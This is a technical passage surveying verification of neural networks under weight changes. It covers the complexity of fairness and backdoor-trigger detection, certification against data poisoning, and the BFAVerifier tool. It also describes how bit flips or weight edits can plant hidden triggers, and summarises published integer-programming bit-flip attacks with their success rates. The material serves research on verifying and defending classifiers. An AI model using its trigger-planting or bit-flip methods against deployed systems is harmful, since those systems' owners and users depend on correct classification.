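For 16-bit arithmetic and 1,000 inputs, γ is about 0.63, which makes the larger box useless. Murray's own certifier, which bounds the effect of rounding on the outputs, also certified nothing at 16 bits. At 32 bits, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.4% to 95.2% for the digit classifier and from 36.0% to 17.0% for a classifier of small colour photographs. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised the photograph classifier's share to 27.5%.

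Verifying the program code directly would avoid the need for a separate rounding bound, but current tools are not ready for it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks involving neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and an incorrect one on 3%.

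## How do fairness and backdoor checks relate to robustness under weight changes?

Zhang and colleagues say that their definition of bit-flip tolerance covers safety, robustness, counterfactual fairness and the absence of backdoors. The definition places a condition φ on one input and a condition ψ on its output. Safety and robustness have this form, but fairness compares two inputs, so it needs a second copy of the network. A backdoor works on many inputs at once, and most questions about backdoors need an "exists" followed by a "for all", which the definition lacks.

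### Counterfactual fairness compares two inputs

A classifier is counterfactually fair if changing a protected attribute, such as sex, never changes the class. Wurm describes the change by a map ι that undoes itself, for example t ↦ 1 − t for an attribute coded as 0 or 1, and requires

c(θ, x) = c(θ, ιx)

for every x in a region A that also contains ιx. This version leaves all other inputs as they are, even those that would in reality depend on the protected attribute.

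A condition on a single output cannot express fairness, because either class is acceptable as long as both inputs get the same one. Placing two copies of the network side by side solves this. The doubled network takes a pair (x, x′) as input, φ requires x′ = ιx, and ψ requires both copies to output the same class. A certificate for a violation consists of an activation pattern for each copy and two different classes, and one linear program checks it. Fairness with fixed weights is therefore in coNP.

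Wurm proves hardness with the clause-counting network. If M(z) is its count for a formula with k clauses, then

r(z) = ReLU(M(z) − (k − 1))

is 1 at every satisfying assignment, and it is 0 everywhere if the formula has none. The full network has one more input, the protected attribute t between 0 and 1, and the outputs

y₁ = 1, y₂ = ReLU(2 − 2u), where u = ReLU(r(z) + t − 1).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, u is always 0 and y₂ is always 2, so every input is in class 2 and the network is fair. If z is a satisfying assignment, t = 1 gives y₂ = 0 and class 1, while t = 0 gives y₂ = 2 and class 2, so the network is unfair. Counterfactual fairness is therefore coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

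Verifying monotonicity, another property that compares two inputs, is also hard, by a proof that uses the same r(z). Regulators require monotonicity of some credit and insurance scores, meaning that the score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The output ReLU(r(z) − t) is constant if the formula is unsatisfiable and otherwise falls somewhere as t rises.

### Both copies must read the same changed weights

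With weight changes, fairness becomes

∀p ∈ P ∀x ∈ A: c(p, x) = c(p, ιx),

with the same p on both sides. The 4-bit network shows how this differs from robustness. Let x₂ be the protected attribute, so that ι maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 1 − x₂), and let A be the unit square.

| Single bit flip | Class of (1, 0) | Class of (1, 1) | Robust on A | Fair on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
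| Bias of y₂ from 0 to 4/7 | 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| Weight from −0.7 to 0.1 | 2 | 1 | no | no |

A proof that every input in A keeps one class under every flip also proves fairness. The second row shows that the converse is false.

Applying the definition of Zhang and colleagues directly to the doubled network tests the wrong property. With a budget of one parameter, an attacker can raise the bias in only one copy. The copies then output classes 2 and 1, a violation that no real fault can cause. Passing this test would show that no flip changes the class of any input in the square, which is a much stronger property than fairness. An exact encoding has to apply each flip to both copies, as in a network with shared weights.

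For bit flips, this adds little work. The certificate lists the flips once, followed by the two activation patterns and the two classes, and the check is still a single linear program. Fairness under bit flips is therefore coNP-complete if the budget is part of the instance, since a budget of zero gives the fixed-weight problem.

Weights that vary over intervals are harder to handle. The derivation for independent weights replaced each product w·y by a variable p and recovered the weight as p/y. Two copies have two products, p = w·y and p′ = w·y′, and a common weight exists only if

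p·y′ = p′·y.

This equation is quadratic, so the linear program no longer suffices. Finding a violation is still in ∃R.

Wurm does not determine the complexity of checking fairness under weight changes. For networks with shared weights, hardness follows from the earlier construction, whose output s is 0 exactly when the weights solve a set of equations. Let the network's two outputs be 0 and s + ReLU(1 − t). The class is 1 when t = 1 and s = 0, and it is 2 when t = 1 and s is not 0, or when t < 1. Changing t can therefore change the class, which makes the network unfair, exactly when the equations have a solution, so finding a violation is ∃R-complete.

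For independent weights, the second copy can supply the sharing if the property may compare output values. Suppose t is 0 in the first copy and 1 in the second. To encode a·b = 1, let

v_a = p_a(1 − t), m = q(v_a + t), v_b = p_b(1 − t),

with an interval for each of p_a, q and p_b. The first copy gives m = q·p_a and the second gives m = q. If a violation means that m is 1 in the first copy and that m in the second copy equals v_b in the first, then q = p_b and p_a·p_b = 1. Each uncertain weight is on one connection, yet finding such a violation is ∃R-complete.

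This construction doesn't carry over to counterfactual fairness, which compares only classes, so it seems to be open whether fairness with independent weights is ∃R-hard. In a bounded input box, a violation in which both classes win by at least a given ε has a short rational certificate, as before, so any extra difficulty comes from near-ties.

### Finding a backdoor trigger

A backdoored network classifies ordinary inputs normally but assigns inputs with a certain trigger, such as a small white square in one corner, to a class chosen by the attacker. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but they can also edit the trained parameters directly, as Pham and Sun (2022) point out in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*.

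Let x[τ] be the input x with the pixels of a patch overwritten by the values τ, and let j be the attacker's class. If the trigger is known, the question is whether

∀x ∈ A: c(θ, x[τ]) = j.

This is input robustness on a region in which the patch pixels are fixed, so one run of an ordinary verifier can answer it. If the trigger is unknown, the question becomes

∃τ ∀x ∈ A: c(θ, x[τ]) = j.

Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂-complete when each patch pixel has finitely many possible values. Σ₂ is the class of "exists, for all" problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

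The reduction starts from the problem of deciding whether some u makes a formula F(u, v) true for every v, where F joins three literals by "and" within each group and joins the groups by "or". The negation of F is a 3SAT formula with k clauses, so F is true for every v exactly when no v satisfies all k clauses. The network's first output is M(u, v), the count of satisfied clauses, and its second is k − ½. The patch consists of the inputs u, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the attacker's class is 2. Rounding real values of v never lowers the clause count, so a patch u is a trigger exactly when it makes F true for every v.

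For the earlier example "is there a u that makes (u or v) true for every v?", the negation is (not u) and (not v), and the second output is 1.5. With u = 1, the count is at most 1, so the network puts every input in class 2 and u = 1 is a trigger. With u = 0, the input v = 0 gives a count of 2 and class 1, so u = 0 is not a trigger.

A robustness verifier solves problems in coNP. Wurm concludes that no method can decide every case with polynomially many queries to such a verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level, which most researchers doubt.

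A network has no backdoor trigger if every patch τ fails on some input x, which is a "for all, exists" statement. The definition of Zhang and colleagues has only "for all". One way to make backdoor absence fit is to prove the stronger property that stamped inputs keep their correct class whatever the patch contains. Another is to replace A with a fixed list of K images, use K copies of the network that share one patch, and have ψ require that at least one copy avoids class j. This leaves "for all τ" as the only quantifier and puts the problem in coNP, but with weight changes all K copies must again use the same weights.

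### Triggers with real-valued pixels

Wurm's reduction fails if patch pixels can take any real value. At u = ½, the network computes 0 for both u and (not u), so the attacker can avoid choosing a truth value. For the single clause (u or not u), no 0/1 patch forces class 2, because the clause is always true. The patch u = ½ forces class 2 because it lowers the count to 0, below the second output of ½. Wurm shows that the real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ and leaves open whether it is Σ₂-hard.

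A small addition to the network, not in Wurm's paper, shows that it is. The function

d(z) = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − ½) + ReLU(z − 1)

is the distance from z to the nearer of 0 and 1 when z lies between them, and 0 otherwise. Add 2k·d(u_a) to the first output for every patch pixel u_a. This changes nothing for 0/1 patches. Now take any real patch whose rounded version lets some v satisfy all k clauses. A literal that is true after rounding had at least the value 1 − 2d(u_a) before, so each clause loses at most 2d(u_a) for one of its pixels. The added terms make up for all k losses. The first output is therefore at least k for this v, and the class is 1. A real patch can be a trigger only if its rounded version is one too, so finding real-valued triggers is also Σ₂-complete.

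Some detection methods search for triggers by gradient descent over continuous pixel values. Wurm suggests that this could explain why they sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. The explanation works for patches with two possible values but is weaker for ordinary images, which have 256 brightness levels. In the example above, the level 128/255 is close enough to ½ to force class 2, so the trigger found by the continuous search is a real one.

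### A verifier for the absence of triggers

Pham and Sun allow for imperfect triggers. Their verifier tries to show that no patch of a given size, stamped at the same position on every image, has a success rate of at least ρ, where the success rate is the share of images that the patch sends to the target class. Such a patch would work on all of K randomly chosen images with probability at least about ρ^K. The verifier repeatedly draws K images and tries to prove that no single patch works on all of them. For ρ = 0.9 and K = 5, ρ^K is about 0.59, so if these proofs succeed for clearly more than 41% of the draws, a trigger with a success rate of 90% is unlikely to exist. The guarantee is statistical, and the tests allowed an error rate of 1%.

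To prove that no patch works on a set of images, the verifier lets the patch pixels vary over their whole range and computes linear bounds on the outputs for each image. A solver then checks whether any one patch satisfies the resulting constraints for all the images. Because the bounds are loose, a solution may not be a real trigger, so an optimiser then searches for one.

On 51 networks for handwritten digits, with 3 × 3 pixel patches, this inner check succeeded for 455 of 510 combinations of network and target class. Each check used the first 100 test images, except those that the network misclassified or already put in the target class. However, the check would usually miss a trigger that works on 95% of images, because such a trigger would work on all of 100 random images less than 1% of the time.

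The full statistical test was much slower, and some runs reached the ten-hour time limit. Pham and Sun ran it on six small networks. In the best setting, ρ = 0.9 and K = 5, it verified all ten target classes for three networks and nine for a fourth. At ρ = 0.8, the search also found working triggers for two classes in a network trained on clean data, so a trigger can exist even if nobody planted it.

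Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find. Wurm explains that neither this result nor Σ₂-completeness implies the other, because their result concerns one specially constructed kind of backdoor, while Σ₂-completeness concerns the hardest instances of the general problem.

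### Planting a trigger by changing weights

Even if a network has no trigger, a weight change might create one. To stay unnoticed, the changed network should also classify clean inputs as before:

∃p ∈ P ∃τ ∀x ∈ A: c(p, x[τ]) = j and c(p, x) = c(θ, x).

One bit flip is enough in the 4-bit network. Let x₂ be the patch and let x₁ range from 0.1 to 1. The nominal network assigns class 1 throughout the unit square, so it has no trigger for class 2. After the flip that turns the weight −0.7 into 0.1, the patch x₂ = 0 gives

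y₁ = −0.1x₁, y₂ = (0.3/7)x₁,

and therefore class 2 for every x₁ in the range. Inputs with x₂ above 0.22 remain in class 1. If clean inputs all have x₂ = 1, testing on them would reveal nothing. By contrast, the flip that raises the bias of y₂ to 4/7 sends every input to class 2, and the first test would expose it. Compression can have a similar effect, since some backdoors become active only after low-rank compression.

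Wurm's classification does not include planted triggers, but their quantifiers indicate where they fit. If the weight changes are bit flips and the trigger's pixels take finitely many values, both the flips and the trigger have short descriptions, so the problem is in Σ₂. It is Σ₂-complete if the flip budget is part of the instance, because a budget of zero gives ordinary trigger detection, which is Σ₂-hard.

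If the trigger is known, only the flips remain to be found. With a constant limit on the number of flips, there are polynomially many changed networks, and a no-answer has a short certificate: one failing input for each of them. The problem is then in coNP. Without a constant limit it is Σ₂-complete. To prove this, we replace each patch pixel in Wurm's reduction by a weight of 0 or 1 on a constant input. (An extra input that is 1 only when the trigger is present can keep all clean inputs in class 1.)

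When weights range over intervals, the problem is in ∃∀R, the version of Σ₂ with real numbers and polynomial constraints. Independent weights do not obviously make it easier, because the same weights must work for every input, as in training.

### Repair asks the same question for the owner

If verification finds a violation, the owner may want to fix the network with a small weight change. Repair asks whether

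∃p ∈ P ∀x ∈ A: N_p(x) ∈ B,

where B now contains the good outputs and P allows changes to at most a given number of parameters. This has the same form as planting a known trigger.

The two-unit network from the first section misclassified (3, 0), a point in the box of radius 1 around (2, 1). Its outputs are x₁ + x₂ and, when the second unit is on, w(x₁ − x₂), with w = 2. At (3, 0) these are 3 and 3w, so the network assigns class 1 only if w ≤ 1. Setting w to 1 puts the whole box in class 1, because x₂ is never negative there and ties go to class 1. But this repair has no margin, so if the stored weight were rounded up to 1.01, the network would put (3, 0) in class 2 again.

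Wurm describes repair tools that search over real-valued weights and round the result, and warns that rounding changes the problem. Repair is in Σ₂ if the new weights come from a finite grid and in ∃∀R if they can vary continuously. Wurm conjectures that each version is complete for its class. The construction with weights in place of patch pixels proves Σ₂-completeness, since "the clause count is at most k − ½ for every input" is a valid repair goal. Whether the continuous version is ∃∀R-complete remains open.

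| Question | Quantifiers | Bit flips or a finite grid | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the network fair under every change? | ∀p ∀x | coNP-complete | in ∀R; complete for shared weights |
| Can a change plant a known trigger? | ∃p ∀x | Σ₂-complete; in coNP for a constant number of flips | in ∃∀R |
| Can a change plant any trigger? | ∃p ∃τ ∀x | Σ₂-complete | in ∃∀R |
| Can a change repair the network? | ∃p ∀x | Σ₂-complete | in ∃∀R |

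An owner who expects many updates can instead look for a region of safe weights in advance. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) search for the largest connected region in which all weights provably meet a specification. They then project each update onto this region, so the guarantee holds whatever data or training algorithm produced the update. Their method searches for the set of allowed weight changes, which is given in advance in the weight robustness problem.

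### Bounding the weights that poisoned training can reach

Poisoned training data affects a network only through its weights. If a weight box contains every result that poisoned training could produce, a proof of weight robustness for the box is also a certificate against poisoning. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute such a box during training. They assume that the attacker can alter at most n examples in each batch, and that the initial weights and the order of the data are fixed. The method works as follows:

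1. Start with intervals of width zero at the initial weights.
2. For each example in a batch, bound its gradient over all weights in the current box, both with and without poisoning.
3. For each parameter, add up the bounds, assuming that the attacker poisons the n examples that can move this parameter the most.
4. Subtract the resulting range of updates, multiplied by the learning rate, from the parameter's interval.

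The final box can contain weights that no attack produces, because step 3 may choose different examples for every parameter. Step 4 loosens the box further because its interval calculation treats each weight and its gradient as independent. For example, if a weight w has the loss w²/2 and the learning rate is 0.1, each training step multiplies w by 0.9, so the range from −1 to 1 shrinks to −0.9 to 0.9. The interval calculation instead gives −1.1 to 1.1. The intervals can therefore never shrink, and useful certificates often require large batches and few passes through the data.

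Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a classifier of retinal scans in batches of 6,000, half of them showing a condition that was absent from the earlier training. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch were wrong. Against backdoors, they also let the attacker alter each test image slightly. The certificate then has to cover every weight in the box and every altered image, which is the whole-region question. Because it allows a different trigger for each image, it proves a stronger property than necessary, but it avoids the search for a common trigger. This was too demanding for the retinal classifier, whose guaranteed accuracy fell below 50% with changes of 0.009 per pixel, even without poisoning.

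*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a prediction certified correct if every setting of the weights in the box gives the true label, and certified stable if every setting gives the nominal class. The paper also measures how much of the box's looseness comes from interval arithmetic. For a model with ten parameters, 128 training examples and one flipped label, interval arithmetic took 2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 340. A mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, covering the whole training run, reduced the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes. No box narrower than the program's would have been sound, because for every parameter some label flip reached each end of the interval. A small gap remained between the certified and the truly safe predictions, because the box also contains combinations of weights that no single label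 flip produces.

*MIBP-Cert* (2024) takes a middle course. It computes exact bounds for each training step and loosens the set of possible weights only between steps.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode the changed data, every training step and the final predictions in one program with quadratic constraints. The solver therefore considers only weights that training can reach, rather than every weight setting in a box. Their method is the first that is both sound and complete for poisoning of ordinary gradient-based training, but so far they have applied it only to linear models. With 100 training points, the solver found the worst attack and proved it optimal within an hour for up to five flipped labels. With more flipped labels, it still returned a sound bound. Earlier incomplete methods could not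 guarantee any accuracy above 0% in any of the paper's experiments.

One advantage of certificates based on a weight box over the exact method is that they can also cover hardware faults. If poisoning can move a weight anywhere in [l, u] and a later fault can shift it by up to δ, a proof for [l − δ, u + δ] covers both.

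## How can a verifier prove that no bit flip changes the classification?

The simplest method is to build every network that an attacker could produce and check each one with an ordinary robustness verifier. A digit classifier tested by Zhang and colleagues has 109,700 parameters. If each parameter has 8 bits and the attacker can flip up to four bits in a single parameter, each parameter has 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 162 possible new values, so there are about 17.8 million networks to check.

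This is manageable for a single input, but for a region of inputs each network needs its own verification run. BFAVerifier, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, avoids most of these runs by checking many new values of a parameter together. It has two stages:

1. For each parameter in turn, a fast calculation of bounds tries to prove that no permitted flip in that parameter changes the class anywhere in the region.
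2. If some parameters remain unproved, a MILP solver looks for a damaging flip among them. It either finds one or proves that none exists.

The first stage takes polynomial time but may fail to prove that a safe parameter is safe. The second stage always gives an answer but can take exponential time.

### Covering the flips with intervals

The 4-bit network stores the weight −0.7 as −7. Flipping one bit changes this to −8, −5, −3 or 1. The first stage replaces the weight with two intervals, one for the negative values and one for the non-negative values. Here, the first interval is [−8, −3], which also contains the unflipped value −7, and the second is the single value 1.

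If the bounds for an interval are too loose for a proof, BFAVerifier splits the interval at its midpoint and shrinks each half to the flipped values inside it. For example, [−8, −3] becomes [−8, −7] and [−5, −3]. It keeps splitting until the proof succeeds, or until it fails for an interval with only one value. In the worst case this takes about twice as many runs as enumeration, but often a single run covers dozens of flips.

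### How SymPoly bounds an uncertain weight

The bounds come from SymPoly, an extension of DeepPoly. DeepPoly gives every unit a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the values of the previous layer. It then substitutes these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain, and computes the smallest value of the lower bound and the largest value of the upper bound over the input region.

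Weighted sums with fixed weights need no approximation. For a unit h = ReLU(z) with z between l and u, there are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, then h = z.
- If u ≤ 0, then h = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper bound is the straight line h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower bound is either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two bounds.

SymPoly adds rules for a weight w that ranges over [w_l, w_u]. Let A and B be the lower and upper bounds that DeepPoly gives for h.

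| Weight interval | Lower bound on w·h | Upper bound on w·h |
|---|---|---|
| w_l ≥ 0 | w_l·A | w_u·B |
| w_u ≤ 0 | w_l·B | w_u·A |
| w_l < 0 < w_u | w_l·B | w_u·B |

The rules are sound because h is never negative, so w·h lies between w_l·h and w_u·h. The last rule is the loosest, which is one reason the first stage separates negative from positive values.

If an input x ranges from x_l < 0 to x_u > 0, SymPoly bounds its product with the weight using two straight lines. The upper line joins w_l·x_l at the left end to w_u·x_u at the right end, and the lower line joins w_u·x_l to w_l·x_u. This loses some precision because the lines leave a gap at x = 0, where the product is exactly 0. The rule for an uncertain bias is exact because the bias only shifts the sum up or down.

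### A propagation by hand

Suppose the attacker flips one bit of the weight −0.7 in the 4-bit network. Let x₁ range from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0.25 to 1. The second hidden unit is always on, so

h₁ = ReLU(wx₁ − 0.3x₂), h₂ = 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, 7(y₁ − y₂) = h₂ − 13h₁.

The class stays 1 as long as h₂ − 13h₁ is not negative.

For the negative interval, w ranges from −0.8 to −0.3. The first unit's total is then at most −0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂, which is negative, so h₁ = 0. The expression h₂ − 13h₁ is at least 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, so a single run proves that the flips to −8, −5 and −3 are all safe.

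For the remaining flip, w = 0.1. The total z₁ = 0.1x₁ − 0.3x₂ ranges from −0.3 to 0.025, so the unit can be on or off. The upper bound is

h₁ ≤ 0.025(z₁ + 0.3)/0.325 = (z₁ + 0.3)/13.

Substituting backwards gives

h₂ − 13h₁ ≥ 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ − (0.1x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.3) = 0.2x₁ + x₂ − 0.3.

At (0, 0.25) this is −0.05, so the first stage returns "unknown". Splitting the interval cannot help because it holds only one value. Yet the flip is safe, because the true minimum of h₂ − 13h₁ is 0.15, at (1, 0.25). The first stage fails to prove this because the straight line overestimates h₁ at (0, 0.25), where the unit is off.

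The result depends on the region. The table gives the lower bound on h₂ − 13h₁ for different starting values of x₂. A bound of 0 or more proves that the classification does not change in that region.

| x₂ starts at | One interval, −0.8 to 0.1 | Separate intervals | True minimum over all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
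| 0.20 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.08 |

In the second row, separating the signs makes the proof possible. In the third row, only the MILP can show that the parameter is safe, and in the fourth, the MILP finds a real attack.

The zero weight from h₂ to y₁ is an example of the rule for products in a later layer. A single bit flip changes its stored integer to 1, 2, 4 or −8. The first three represent weights w between 0 and 4/7, for which w·h₂ is at least 0. With h₁ = 0, this gives y₁ − y₂ ≥ h₂/7, so these three flips are safe. The flip to −8 makes y₁ − y₂ equal to −h₂, so the verifier sends this parameter to the second stage, which confirms the attack.

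### Turning the choice of a flip into linear constraints

The second stage gives each possible new value of an unproved parameter a variable δ that is 0 or 1. For the weight −1/7 from h₂ to y₂, whose flipped values are 1, −5/7, −3/7 and −2/7, the weight after the attack is

w = −1/7 + (8/7)δ₁ − (4/7)δ₂ − (2/7)δ₃ − (1/7)δ₄.

At most one δ among all the unproved parameters may be 1. (Zhang and colleagues require exactly one, which is enough if the nominal network is known to be robust.)

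The network multiplies this weight by h₂, which produces terms such as δ₁h₂. A product of two unknowns is not linear, but here one of them can only be 0 or 1. If h lies between 0 and a known number U, we can replace δh by a new variable p with the constraints

0 ≤ p ≤ Uδ, h − U(1 − δ) ≤ p ≤ h.

If δ = 0, the first pair forces p to be 0. If δ = 1, the second pair forces p to equal h. So p is always exactly δh, and the output becomes

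y₂ = (6/7)h₁ − (1/7)h₂ + (8/7)p₁ − (4/7)p₂ − (2/7)p₃ − (1/7)p₄.

For the input (1, 1) with δ₁ = 1, h₂ and p₁ are both 1, so y₂ = 1 and the output is class 2, as in the earlier calculation. The bound U must hold in every attacked network as well as the nominal one.

The MILP encodes the ReLU units as it would for fixed weights. Additional 0-or-1 variables record which wrong classes score higher than the required one, and a constraint requires at least one such class. Any solution gives a bit flip that changes the classification and an input for which it does so. If there is no solution, no flip changes the classification.

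This encoding also works for shared weights, because the same δ can appear in many products.

### How much faster than enumeration?

Zhang and colleagues compared the first stage with enumeration on 28 classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They tested each network on 20 images, with three radii (0, 2 and 4, apparently in grey levels out of 255) and up to one, two or four flips in one parameter, for a total of 5,040 tasks. They sampled only 100 weights and up to 100 biases from each layer.

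For 8-bit networks, enumeration with DeepPoly took 488.2 GPU hours and the first stage took 14.8, a 33-fold difference. For 4-bit networks, the times were 72.9 and 14.2 hours. The first stage saves less time for 4-bit networks because bit flips can give a 4-bit parameter at most 15 new values, compared with 162 for an 8-bit parameter with up to four flips.

The first stage was faster than enumeration and proved essentially all the same parameters safe, plus up to 0.11% more. It can prove more because DeepPoly chooses between two lower bounds for many units, and a wider interval can lead to a choice that happens to give tighter bounds, although widening the interval would normally loosen them. Without the repeated splitting, the run took 14.0 hours and missed up to 0.59% of the parameters that enumeration could prove safe.

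The first stage proved 95.2% to 99.0% of the sampled 8-bit parameters safe, depending on the radius and the number of flips. At radius 0 the region is a single image, and bounds for a single image and a fixed weight are exact apart from rounding. So nearly all of the parameters left unproved at radius 0, 1.0% to 1.6% of the sample, must have a flip that changes the class. The share in the whole network may differ, because the sample takes as many weights from the small output layer as from the much larger first layer.

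### Proofs, attacks and timeouts for whole networks

In the other experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any parameter of the network. All the input regions were robust before the attack. A task counts as solved whether BFAVerifier proves tolerance or finds a damaging flip.

BFAVerifier solved all 2,160 tasks on twelve small digit classifiers, with about 8,000 to 52,000 parameters. Detailed results are available for 120 of these tasks, each with 8-bit parameters, a single image and one flip. The table also shows results for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system described earlier, and for two larger digit classifiers at both bit widths.

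| Networks | Tasks | Proved by stage 1 | Proved by MILP | Attack found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers (detailed subset) | 120 | 47 | 4 | 69 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 165 | 11 | 3 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 100 | 360 | 302 | 14 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, five hidden layers of 100 | 360 | 290 | 6 | 10 | 54 |

The published summary lists all 360 tasks in the third row as solved by BFAVerifier, but 34 timed out, so it solved 326. The detailed results for each radius confirm this.

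On the ACAS Xu networks, BFAVerifier solved 147 of the 165 tasks, but in 133 of them it found an attack on a single parameter that breaks a safety property. Only 14 ended in a proof, and 13 of those concerned the same property, that the network advises "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder. For five of the six properties, the first stage had proved at least 99.5% of the parameters safe on average. But each network has about 13,000 parameters, so even 99.9% leaves about 13 unproved, and one bad flip among them is enough to break the property. Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions of the networks because DeepPoly could prove few of the properties for the originals, even without any flips.

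For the two larger digit classifiers, all 88 timeouts occurred at radius 4, where they made up 37% of the tasks. The size of the MILP partly explains these timeouts. With 8-bit parameters, four flips and radius 4, the first stage left about 0.6% of the parameters unproved. That is roughly 700 parameters with 162 possible values each, so the flips alone require more than 100,000 variables. Extending the time limit from one hour to four settled more tasks, most of them with proofs.

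The tests also included networks with layers of 512 or 1,024 units and up to 6 million parameters. Zhang et al. (2025), a longer version of the paper posted on a co-author's website, reports that BFAVerifier could not verify any of these networks within an hour. One task for a network with three layers of 512 units took about 14 hours, even though only one bit flip was allowed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more robust to bit flips. At radius 0, BFAVerifier found an attack in one of 240 tasks on the two larger classifiers, compared with 69 of 120 on the small ones. But size does not explain everything, since in the detailed subset the largest of the small networks failed on all 20 images, while one with about half as many parameters passed on all 20. With one trained network per configuration, the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from chance differences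 in training.

### What a proof from BFAVerifier covers

A proof covers changes to only one parameter, and two flips that each preserve the class can change it together. This happens in the 4-bit network for the input (1, 1). Flipping one bit of the weight from x₁ to h₂ lowers that weight from 0.3 to 0.1. The outputs are then 0 and −0.11, so the class is 1. Flipping only the lowest bit in the bias of y₂ raises that bias from 0 to 1/7. Both outputs are then 0, and the tie goes to class 1. With both flips, the outputs are 0 and 0.03, so the class is 2.

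Zhang and colleagues explain how to rewrite a convolutional layer as a fully connected one in which the attacked weight appears many times. The number of possible attacks does not grow, because every copy has the same new value. However, SymPoly bounds each copy as a separate weight, so Zhang and colleagues expect a significant loss of precision. They report no experiments on convolutional networks. The MILP would still be exact, but it would need a separate product variable for each combination of use and new value, or 8,000 variables for a weight with 1,000 uses and eight possible flips.

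The method also extends to sigmoid and tanh activations, and it proved 347 and 311 of 360 tasks for two such networks. Only the first stage extends as intended, because an MILP can only approximate these curved functions with straight pieces. BFAVerifier is therefore sound but incomplete for these networks.

Networks that keep some parameters at higher precision need wider intervals for those parameters. In principle this is a small change to the first stage, but the experiments do not include it. Zhang and colleagues think verifying networks with floating-point weights is hardly worthwhile, because flipping bits in the exponent can almost always compromise them. They recommend testing or attacking such networks instead.

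The first stage ran with a setting that keeps its bounds sound despite floating-point rounding, but the paper describes no such protection for the MILP solver. Rounding errors in a solver allowed the hidden backdoor in the earlier MIPVerify example, so a proof that needs only the first stage is more trustworthy.

### Protecting the weights that remain unproved

The first stage is useful even when it doesn't complete the proof. It lists the parameters it could not prove safe, and this list includes every parameter with a damaging flip. If the owner protects all the listed parameters, for instance with error-correcting memory, the network tolerates any attack on a single parameter. The owner then doesn't need to run the MILP, although running it might shorten the list.

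Zhang and colleagues give 0.01% of the parameters as an example of how few might need protection. In their ACAS Xu experiments, the lists of vulnerable parameters contained between 0.1% and 2% of the parameters on average, or about 13 to 270 per network. Vulnerable parameters were more common in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks and in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers, so a rule such as "protect the last layer" would not have worked for both kinds of network.

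Each list applies to one input region and one property. Protecting a network for several regions requires the union of their lists, and the proof doesn't cover inputs outside those regions. This is a bigger problem for a digit classifier tested around 20 images than for ACAS Xu, whose properties describe whole classes of encounters. The guarantee also assumes that only one parameter changes. In the example with two flips, neither flip alone would put its parameter on the list for the single input (1, 1), but the two together are damaging.

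Most work on selective protection ranks weights or bits by measured damage instead:

- *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) uses scores for each weight's contribution to the output to decide which weights to protect by redundancy. In tests on two image classifiers, flips in the weights with the highest scores reduced accuracy more than flips chosen by the other methods it compared.
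- *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) protects certain bit positions in every weight. When faults affected one stored number in 100 in an image generator, errors in the lowest bits left the image quality near 27 decibels, while errors in the sign and exponent bits reduced it to below 10.
- *SANAI* (2026) embeds error-correcting information in the weights themselves and uses a secret key to protect it against attackers.

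Measured rankings work for large networks and can handle many simultaneous faults, which BFAVerifier cannot. But they don't prove that the unprotected weights are harmless. Flipping one bit in a weight with a low average effect may still change the class of an important input.

### Searching for attacks with integer programming

Attackers can also use integer programming. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats each bit as a variable that is 0 or 1 and looks for a small set of flips that moves one chosen image to a chosen class without affecting other images much. The attack minimizes the sum of a penalty for missing the target class and a penalty for errors on a set of ordinary images, with a limit on the number of flips. It can change only the last-layer weights that lead to the original class or the target class.

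The solver replaces the 0-or-1 variables with real numbers between 0 and 1. Each such number b satisfies (b − ½)² ≤ ¼, with equality only at 0 and 1. If there are N variables, requiring these squares to add up to N/4 forces every variable to be 0 or 1. The solver alternates between steps that satisfy the different constraints and steps that reduce the objective.

The attack succeeded for every chosen image on an 8-bit ResNet-18 classifier, with an average of 7.37 flips, and reduced accuracy on other images by only 0.09 percentage points. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, extended the method to search for flips and an image trigger at the same time. With an average of 3.4 flips, the network assigned 95.63% of images carrying the trigger to the target class.

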